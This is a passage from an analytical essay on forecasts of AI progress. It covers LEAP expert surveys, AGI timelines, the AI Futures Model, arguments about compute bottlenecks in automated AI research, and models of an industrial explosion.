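The surveys ask for three kinds of answer. For events that either happen or don't, panelists give a probability. For quantities, they usually give three values: one that they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 75% chance. A few questions ask only for a single best guess. Because panelists state ranges, Murphy and colleagues can separate how unsure each expert is from how much the experts disagree. They fit a distribution to each person's three values, combine all the distributions into one, and split its variance:

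total variance = average variance of the individual experts' distributions + variance of the individual experts' means.

One question asked what share of US working hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median forecast was 18%, up from about 4% in late 2024. The combined distribution had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Individual experts' uncertainty accounted for 53% of the variance, and disagreement between experts accounted for 47%. A typical expert's own forecast had a standard deviation of about 16 points, and the experts' average forecasts had a standard deviation of about 15. Across all the questions with ranges, the split was also close to even.

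The panellists' disagreements had little to do with their professions. As groups, economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers, with small and rarely significant differences. Economists were not much more sceptical of rapid change than the people building AI.

### A predicted share reported as a probability

The first survey described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. In the rapid one, it outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The survey asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the progress that had occurred. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one.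 Murphy and colleagues first reported these figures as the chances that the average expert gave each scenario, which the survey had not asked for.

Yarrow Bouchard, an online forum participant, noticed the discrepancy in November 2025. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), worked out why it matters. A panelist who expects some colleagues to misjudge what happened should not answer with their own probability of rapid progress.

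Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a probability p. If it happens, they expect a share a of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, they expect a share b to choose it anyway. Their best forecast of the share is then

s = p × a + (1 − p) × b,

because the institute scores these answers by squared error, and the expected value minimises that. Solving for the probability gives p = (s − b) / (a − b). The same answer of 23% can therefore come from very different beliefs:

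| Expected share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Expected share choosing "rapid" if it is not | Chance of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 70% | 5% | 28% |

The survey didn't ask for a or b, so nobody can recover p from the answers. Many panelists probably didn't do this calculation. At least one superforecaster admitted answering with his own probability of the scenario, and the question was three and a half pages long, with no reminder at the end of what panelists were being asked. The 23% is therefore likely a mixture of answers to different questions.

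The institute corrected its text, which now gives 23% as the share of panelists the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking about a vote because votes can be counted, while a direct question about the scenarios could not be scored if people disagree in 2030 about which one happened, as they may. titotal concedes that this is a good reason to ask about the vote, but it doesn't rule out also asking panelists directly what they believe. Ezra Karger of the institute added that the report's main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence. The error affects only one of 18 questions, but that question is the closest to the dispute over rapid automation.

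Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even the slow scenario has household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, which many forecasters don't expect by 2030. Forecasters who expected less had no lower scenario to choose, and seeing such robots described as slow progress may have led others to raise their forecasts.

### Forecasts about AI research

In its fourth survey, in November and December 2025, the institute examined the idea that AI could speed up its own development. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports the results. Most questions concerned things that such a feedback loop would affect: investment in computing, the value of AI companies and how many people they hire.

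The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a combined capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, which is growth of about 17% a year, or a doubling every four and a half years. The median forecast for leading AI companies was that market value per employee would rise from $14.2 million in late 2025 to $20 million at the end of 2030, or less than 7% a year. Investors would probably value these companies at much more per remaining employee if AI were about to do most of their research. The typical panelist therefore seems to have expected strong growth of a familiar kind.

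The panel found it more plausible that very small companies would reach very high valuations. The median expert gave a 50% chance that, by the end of 2032, at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each have reported a valuation of $10 billion or more. The corresponding year was 2033 for superforecasters and 2031 for the public.

The answers about hiring are harder to interpret. About 7% of new recruits at 15 large technology companies had a year's experience or less, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023, and the median expert expected the share to be about 8% in 2040. Some panelists attributed this to AI doing junior work, and others to the general economy. Panelists also gave different reasons for their data centre forecasts. Some thought a financial bubble was driving construction, while others expected AI agents to earn the money back. Two panelists can therefore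 give the same number but disagree about whether AI is automating research.

AI systems soon exceeded the panel's direct forecasts of their capabilities. The median forecast for 2026 on a hard programming benchmark was 14%, but a new model scored 33% before the institute published the panel's results.

### The panel's date for AGI

In April and May 2026, the institute asked the LEAP panelists when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This definition is less demanding than AI Impacts' "every task" because it does not require robots, but more demanding because the system must be on sale rather than merely feasible.

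Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. They then forecast when this would happen, assuming it did. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that it would happen. The median forecasts for when, if it did happen, were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

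The year 2050 is therefore the median only for the futures in which AGI arrives this century. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 gives the unconditional ones:

| Year | Chance by then if AGI arrives before 2100 | Unconditional chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional median is the year in which the last column reaches 50%. That requires a conditional probability of 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, halfway between the 50% and 75% that the panel gave for 2050 and 2065. If the probability is spread evenly over those fifteen years, the median falls in about 2057, seven years later than the published date. This is approximate because it multiplies the median answers to two questions, which may come from different people. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their unconditional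 median is later than 2047.

Even 2057 may be later than the date on which the panel expects the technology to exist, because the question is about when a majority will agree that AGI has arrived, and some people will take time to be convinced. Unlike in the scenario question, panelists estimate the probability of a majority, which they are less likely to confuse with a share of the votes. But the institute has planned only three years of surveys, so the question concerns the opinion of a panel that may not exist in 2050.

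AGI's arrival is also different from its effect on the economy, which the institute measures with the Technological Richter Scale. The statistician Nate Silver devised the scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, and agriculture at level 9, the level for a "technology of the millennium". The institute has also given the industrial revolution as an example of level 9, so a forecast of level 9 or above comes close to a forecast of transformative AI. In spring 2026, experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of reaching at least that level by 2040, up from 32% in summer 2025.

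This seems inconsistent with a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, but part of the difference may come from comparing an average with a median. Panelists may also believe that AI could transform society long before it meets a definition of AGI that covers every desk job.

Forecasts on the scale changed slowly. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took both surveys, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, while the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups.

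On one measure relevant to automated coding, superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than experts. The median superforecaster expected an AI with an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, while the median expert expected one by 2030. Both dates look late, because METR had measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for one model before the survey closed. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the horizon would reach eight hours in another six months.

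### Would automated research make AI progress three times faster?

Surveys that ask when AGI will arrive test the assumption of rapid automation only indirectly, because a panelist can expect late AGI for many reasons. In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about acceleration directly. The main question was whether AI progress would speed up threefold before 2029. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters.

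They defined "threefold" in terms of effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms. Its growth is the factor by which a developer using the old algorithms would have had to increase computing power to match a new model. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold.

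The threshold was a two-year period in which effective compute grew by the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If it had grown tenfold in each of those six years, or a millionfold in all, a threefold acceleration would mean millionfold growth in two years, or a thousandfold each year. Tripling the speed of progress cubes the annual growth factor instead of tripling it, which would give only thirtyfold growth a year. The two years had to end before 2029, so the acceleration would have to begin by January 2027 at the latest.

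The experts' median probability for this was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. Neither group thought computing hardware would grow dramatically faster. They thought any acceleration would most likely come from improvements made after a model's initial training.

Participants next considered a scenario in which tests had shown AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' to 20.5%, which almost closed the gap. METR concludes that such tests would resolve most of the disagreement. But nearly all of the movement came from the superforecasters, so the experts either already expected AI to pass such tests or doubted that passing them would lead to a much faster pace. The experts did think a threefold acceleration more likely than not under the stronger condition that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace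 human researchers, while some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

High scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take people about a day, did little to change either group's views. Many participants already expected AI to master those tasks by 2027, and some doubted that such short tasks test the planning and originality that research needs.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about what would follow in the physical world. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For each event, the experts' median probability was above 18%, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised all their estimates when asked to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained.

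In their written explanations, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and they expected AGI to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters were divided on whether the acceleration meant AGI, and they thought technical and physical barriers, along with human intervention, would prevent such sudden changes. The two groups could therefore nearly agree on how likely faster AI research was and still disagree about energy use.

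The percentages are unreliable. There were so few participants that each group's median depends on the one or two people in the middle, and on some questions individuals differed by several orders of magnitude. METR also chose experts with experience of forecasting AI, who don't represent AI researchers in general. The difference over physical consequences is probably too large to be an accident of sampling, though a different choice of experts might well narrow it.

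### What LEAP panelists expect if progress is rapid

LEAP asked its much larger panel conditional questions in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) compares forecasts for a slow scenario, in which AI remains an assistant in 2030, with forecasts for a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave a 1% chance in the slow scenario and a 5% chance in the rapid one that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050.

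Forecasts of cybercrime losses suggest that many panelists expect AI to have a modest effect, at least in the first years. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or by about 27% a year. For 2031, the median expert forecast was $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Even the forecast for rapid progress implies growth of about 22% a year, slower than the recent trend. Panelists may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as better defences. They may also have accepted the premise of superhuman AI without working through what it would change.

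The same survey is relevant to the AI Futures Project's assumption, now explicit, that governments won't intervene to slow AI down. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count as restricting an initial release because both models were already on the market. The 50% is also not the probability of a general slowdown, since blocking one product wouldn't necessarily slow research inside a company.

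## Models that forecast the automation of AI research

METR's pilot study asked people how much automated research would speed up AI progress. Mathematical models instead calculate an answer from explicit assumptions, so a critic can change one assumption and see how much the forecast date changes. The most detailed public example is the AI Futures Model. The AI Futures Project published it in December 2025 to replace the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, and revised it in August 2026.

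### From computing power to a date

The model measures AI capability by effective compute, E, as METR's pilot study did. It is the product of C, the computing power that actually goes into training, and S, the efficiency of the software:

E = C × S

The forecasters enter a projection of C by hand. The model works out S by going round a loop of four steps.

The loop starts with coding. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of E rises. By default the curve levels off at 105% rather than 100%, so that AI can do every task at some finite level of capability. AI also becomes more efficient at tasks it has already taken over. The model divides human programmers and AI among the tasks to get the most coding done, but tasks substitute only weakly for one another, so the tasks AI still can't do limit the total.

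Coding labour and computing power then combine to produce experiments, each with diminishing returns. Quadrupling coding labour about doubles its contribution, and increasing computing power tenfold multiplies its contribution by about 4.5.

The third step calculates research effort by multiplying the number of experiments by research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. A human researcher at the 99.9th percentile has about 3.7 times the taste of the median one. As E grows, AI's taste rises through the human range and then beyond it, and AI replaces the researchers it surpasses. Average taste therefore rises slowly at first, when AI replaces only the weakest researchers, and faster later.

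Finally, research effort improves the software:

growth rate of S = research effort / S^β

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, a fourfold improvement in software halves its growth rate unless research effort doubles. Better software raises E, which automates more coding and improves AI's taste, and these lead to further improvements in software.

Once AI does all the coding, the pace of further progress depends on research taste. Let m be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. If m is larger than β, taste improves faster than ideas get harder, and progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips. With Eli Lifland's parameters, the 2025 version put the chance of this at 38%. There is little evidence to constrain such numbers. For example, the forecasters had survey answers from 12 people to check how taste varies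 among the better human researchers.

The August revision slowed the later stages by including the time needed to train new models, which the first version had ignored. A better algorithm makes automated researchers smarter only after the company has trained a new model with it. The revision also stopped counting AI's contribution twice. The old code was calibrated as if people alone had produced today's trends, and it then added AI's contribution on top, which made the forecast dates too early.

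### Three ways to place the Automated Coder

The forecasters estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs separately from the loop. At first they did this by judging how long a time horizon AI would need before it could replace a company's programmers, then extrapolating the trend. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his requirement for the 80% horizon from three years of work to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

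If every doubling takes four months, the horizon grows from three hours to one year (about 2,000 working hours) in a little over three years. The lower requirement saves about six months. To get a much earlier date, a forecaster has to assume that each doubling is quicker than the last. METR found that changing this assumption could move the model's date from 2028 to 2049. It is also unclear whether any finite horizon on METR's tasks would mean that a company could do without programmers.

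The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* therefore added two other anchors. One is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. The forecasters enter the current uplift and growth rate, and the model calculates the level of capability at which AI alone would be worth more than human programmers alone. The forecasters give this anchor the most weight in all three forecasts, because they find it easier to say what uplift an Automated Coder implies than what time horizon it implies.

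The other anchor is revenue. The leading AI developer's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The forecasters extend this relationship to the revenue they would expect a company to have when it has just built an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to observe but only loosely related to coding ability, because a company can earn more without improving its AI, either by raising its margins or by devoting a larger share of its computing power to customers.

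Kokotajlo got almost the same date from all three anchors, which made him slightly more confident. But he supplied the inputs to all three, and each relies on the same projection of computing power. The forecasters admit that they may have unconsciously favoured parameters that confirmed their views, and Lifland had seen the results of a simplified uplift model before he chose his uplift parameters.

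These are their overall forecasts for the Automated Coder in August 2026, before the November revision, as given in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

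The medians are within 26 months of each other, but the dates in the last column span 40 years. Much of the late tail comes from doubts about what the model leaves out. Lifland allows for a shortage of training data and for undiscovered mistakes. Brendan Halstead worries that unreliable judgement or poor alignment could make AI hard to use for coding even as its technical skill improves.

Halstead also manually adjusted the time between the Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. In three-quarters of the simulations, he capped it at two, five or ten years because the model omits hardware research. He also set a six-month minimum with a probability of 25%, to allow for delays in real research not captured by the equations.

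### The uplift extrapolation worked through

The simplified uplift model needs three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI has no effect, so the forecasters extrapolate the excess over 1 and assume that it doubles at a constant rate. If u is today's uplift, U the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder and D the doubling time, then

waiting time = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians in August 2026 were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20x. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or 4.25 doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Other values for today's uplift give these dates:

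| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Months | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2x | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |

The lowest value is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, and the highest comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026. Each halving of the excess uplift delays the date by one doubling time, so even a large error in today's uplift shifts the date by a couple of years at most. The wait is proportional to the doubling time, so if the excess doubles every ten months instead of every five, the wait grows from 21 months to 42. The required uplift matters least, since raising it from 20x to 32x, the median value in the full model, adds less than four months.

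The evidence for the doubling time is thin. Anthropic's staff reported that uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which would mean the gain above 1x doubled about every two months. But the first figure is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. The forecasters lengthened the estimate to 3.5 months because the model behind the second figure was ahead of the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower. Any exaggeration by the staff would affect the estimated growth rate only if they now exaggerate more or less than they used to.

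A reader commenting on the August update made the more basic objection that AI could provide any amount of uplift and still be unable to work alone. For example, programmers might become 20 times as productive with AI but still have to do one essential task themselves. Their company would lose 95% of its output without AI and all of it without the programmers, so it would keep the programmers, and AI would not yet be an Automated Coder. The full model addresses this by allowing AI to automate 100% of tasks. The simplified model assumes that AI will have reached that point by the time uplift reaches 20x.

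### How a small remainder of human work limits the total

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI can do 95 days' worth of the work, s times as fast as people. If the steps happen one after another, the project now takes 5 + 95/s days. If AI is ten times as fast, the project takes 14.5 days, a speed-up of 6.9. If it is a hundred times as fast, the speed-up is almost 17. Even infinitely fast AI would leave the five days of human work, so the speed-up can never exceed 100/5 = 20. In general, if AI takes over a share f of the original working time, the limit is 1/(1 − f), a result known in computer science as Amdahl's law.

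METR built this limit into its eight-parameter model, offered as a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model. In METR's model, AI automates an ever larger share of research but never all of it, and this share follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve in the logarithm of effective compute. These assumptions give a reason to extrapolate the excess uplift. If uplift equals 1/(1 − f), where f is the automated share, the excess over 1 is f/(1 − f), the ratio of automated to unautomated work. On a logistic curve, this ratio grows exponentially for as long as effective compute does. METR's parameters for early 2026 imply that the ratio doubles every 5 to 14 months, so Kokotajlo's five months is at the fast end.

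METR's median date for automating 99% of AI research is in 2032, even though its assumptions are deliberately conservative. Automating 99% raises the effective amount of human labour a hundredfold, but labour enters research output with an exponent of only about 0.1 to 0.35, so research becomes between 1.6 and 5 times as fast. METR projects 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. Most of that increase comes from computing power, which the model assumes will grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. In this model, a shortage of chips or electricity would slow research even if automation stayed on schedule.

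The serial limit is too strict if people can work around a step that AI can't do, for instance by replacing a slow measurement with extra analysis. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. At σ = 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. Below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either eventually limits output. Above 1, they are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a lack of the other.

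For research tasks, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives a more general limit on the speed-up:

(1 / (1 − f))^(1 / (1 − σ))

With 95% of tasks automated and σ = 0, the ceiling is 20 again. It is about 89 at σ = 1/3, the value in the AI Futures Model for coding tasks, and about 2,200 at 0.61, Tadepalli's central value. Research would approach these ceilings only with unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, but they show how strongly the result depends on σ, which nobody has measured well. The last 5% of human work would hold research back severely only if σ is low.

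### When computing power is the bottleneck

Even if AI did all the thinking, it would have to test its ideas, and large experiments need chips. The usual formal version of this objection treats research output Y as a function of computing power K and cognitive labour L, whether human or artificial:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The weight α describes how important computing power is today. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows without limit. Output then approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ) × K. Measured against today's rate, and with α at 0.5, the ceilings are as follows:

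| σ | ρ | Greatest speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2x |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4x |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6x |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32x |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024x |
| 1 or more | 0 or more | no limit |

Epoch AI pointed to an elasticity of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing and argued that, if AI research is similar, acceleration through software alone would fizzle out before software had become ten times as efficient. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out this argument in order to answer it. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

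The ceilings also depend heavily on α. At ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 32x when α is 0.25, 6x when it is 0.5, and 2x when it is 0.75. If computing power has grown so fast that labs are now short of good researchers, α is small and there is a lot of room for acceleration. METR attributes between 65% and 88% of the returns to computing power, which suggests that α is large and there is little room. The AI Futures Project is just as uncertain, with a 90% range of 2 to about 200 times for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research.

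### Two estimates from the same data

Few people have tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assembled 27 yearly observations of staff, wages, computing power and its price at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies keep their costs down, the ratio of computing power to staff should respond to relative prices as follows:

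ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of computing power. The slope of the fitted line is the elasticity. The estimate is 2.58, which means computing power and labour are strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a lab can run on models close in size to its largest. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

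The two results differ because the price of computing power fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Over the decade, the labs spent a growing share of their money on computing. Raw computing power therefore looks like a substitute for labour, since buyers who spend a larger share on something as it gets cheaper must be using it to replace other things. Experiments look like a complement, since the labs spent a larger share on them even as their price rose and so apparently couldn't do without them. The regression can't show whether progress depends on the total amount of computation or on experiments near the frontier.

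The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing in most years, so they assumed that every lab always used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio that comes from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes in advance the number of near-frontier experiments, one of the inputs whose effect they want to measure. They describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but when they calculated the price of computing power differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1.

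Their model also states what the elasticity decides. Let A be the quality of the algorithms, F the research effort that computing power and labour jointly produce, and

rate of change of A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

where θ is a constant, φ describes how past progress affects further progress, and λ is at most 1 because parallel researchers duplicate one another's work. Suppose AI can replace human researchers and the stock of chips is fixed. If σ is above 1, growth becomes explosive when φ + λ is greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, F has a ceiling, and explosive growth requires φ alone to exceed 1. In that case a fixed number of human researchers would be enough to set off an explosion, and they find this implausible.

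### Replies from those who expect software to be enough

Forethought replies that research needs experiments, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment takes. If an improvement in A reduces the compute needed for a given experiment as much as it reduces the compute needed to run an AI researcher, both inputs to F grow in proportion to A. The condition for explosive growth is then φ + λ > 1, whatever the elasticity.

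A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier count, and that greater efficiency doesn't allow more of them because the frontier moves too. Forethought responds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of AI chips, but algorithms have kept improving. This counts against the estimate of −0.10 in particular. If labour and near-frontier experiments were strict complements, hiring more researchers could not have made up for the fall in the number of experiments.

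Forethought also doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research, because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, whereas automated researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one. Researchers with abundant labour could also choose methods that need little computing, such as extrapolating from small experiments or stopping unpromising ones early.

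Forethought concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 and that the bottleneck would hardly matter in the early stages. The second claim looks optimistic under Forethought's own formula. If α is 0.5, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up research about 32-fold when ρ is 0 but only about tenfold when ρ is −0.2. With a hundred-thousandfold increase, the speedups are about 316-fold and 20-fold. A tenfold speedup would still be extraordinary. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow by a factor of at least 100,000 within a year without more hardware.

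Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, think a software intelligence explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress at recent rates into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years of progress into that time.

### Efficiency as the tighter constraint

Tadepalli's model divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, AI labour becomes abundant, but research is held up by the tasks that people still have to do. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour does not grow. Progress accelerates by itself only if both improve fast enough to more than offset the growing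 difficulty of finding new ideas.

Tadepalli compares growth rates to test whether AI progress would accelerate. Each year, algorithms have become about 2.5 times as efficient and research staff has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors is 0.92 to 0.86, or 1.07, and acceleration requires a ratio above 1. The corresponding ratio for capability is 3.45, which depends on an estimate that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. That estimate assumes that the mix of task lengths in AI research resembles that of the 96 tasks METR uses to measure horizons.

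When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The more robust result is that the efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, none led to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. The central values of other published estimates of the efficiency ratio fall on both sides of 1, from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

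A ratio only just above 1 would also produce a slow explosion. At 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research would take about 5% less time than the one before. If the first took a year, all the later ones together would take another 20. At a ratio of 2, each doubling would take half as long as the last, and all the later ones together would take only one more year. Tadepalli's calculation also covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the chips that experiments need, so it isn't evidence against the objection that experiments are the bottleneck.

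### The critique of the first *AI 2027* model

The AI Futures Model took its present form partly because of its predecessor's failings. In June 2025, titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* examined the code used to forecast when AI 2027's superhuman coder would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that does an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

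The forecasters had given about 40% of their probability to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6. An endless series of such terms has a finite sum:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

After 45 months the horizon is therefore infinite, whatever its starting length. A model that could do only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would still reach any target before the end of the decade. When a reader lowered the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The authors treated the 10% as certain and gave few reasons for it.

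A second curve, which the forecasters called exponential, also accelerated, because the code assumed that AI was speeding up research along the way. When titotal ran this part of the model backwards, it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had put the contribution of AI tools to algorithmic progress at 3–30%. For their preferred method, the forecasters had fitted a curve to scores on the research benchmark RE-Bench, but the simulation instead used dates that they had chosen themselves.

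titotal then drew six curves through METR's data, each with a plausible story behind it. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. In a separate comparison, titotal fitted two curves with three adjustable parameters each. They matched the data almost equally well, yet by 2030 one reached infinity and the other a horizon of only a few months. With 11 data points, a good fit to the past could not justify choosing one over the other.

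Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that a graph they had publicised did not represent their model, withdrew one argument for the accelerating curve and promised to explain that the RE-Bench dates were partly based on judgement. They disagreed that a model should contain only what data can confirm, because they thought omitting AI's poorly measured effect on research would be a worse error than guessing its size. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, another commentator attributed much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely a model must match past data, and thought titotal too strict in places.

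Lifland had already prepared an update that treated the 10% as uncertain and often delayed the start of the acceleration. It moved the median dates to 2029 and 2030, with a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the replacement model in December put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed a smaller speed-up of research before coding was fully automated. titotal had questioned that speed-up by running the old model backwards. The uplift anchor of August 2026 then made the date less dependent on the shape of the time-horizon curve.

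Later data support the forecasters' choice of a starting doubling time of about four and a half months. titotal had objected that this recent pace might be temporary and that the long-term average was seven months. METR later estimated a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, for the period since 2023, and the AI Futures Project found that new models in early 2026 were still following the fast trend. But a constant doubling time of 4.3 months doesn't confirm the accelerating curve, and the objection that the curve reaches infinity from any starting point still stands.

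## Models that forecast self-expanding automated industry

The AI Futures Model stops at cognitive milestones, so a forecast of economic transformation also needs an estimate of how fast industry can grow once AI can run it. Bullish forecasters expect an industrial explosion, a feedback loop in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. How fast this loop runs depends on how long the whole industrial system, from mines to power plants, takes to build a copy of itself.

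### Three stages of automation

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect this loop to start later and run more slowly than the one in AI research. They estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency at least once a year, while robot technology takes one to four years.

In Davidson and Hadshar's model, AI at first only directs human workers. They multiply three gains: about 2x from making ordinary manual workers nearly as productive as the best ones, about 3x from doing the same for firms, and about 2x from moving people out of automated office jobs into manual work. The product is 12, and they estimate that physical output would rise about tenfold.

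The gains for workers and firms depend on how much productivity varies today among those doing similar work. This variation is much smaller when inputs include machinery and materials as well as labour. In his 2026 technical series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, cites US statistics showing that a factory at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more per unit of input than the average one. AI could plausibly close only about a third of the spread. Better instructions alone therefore couldn't raise output tenfold, which would take far more steel, machines and electricity.

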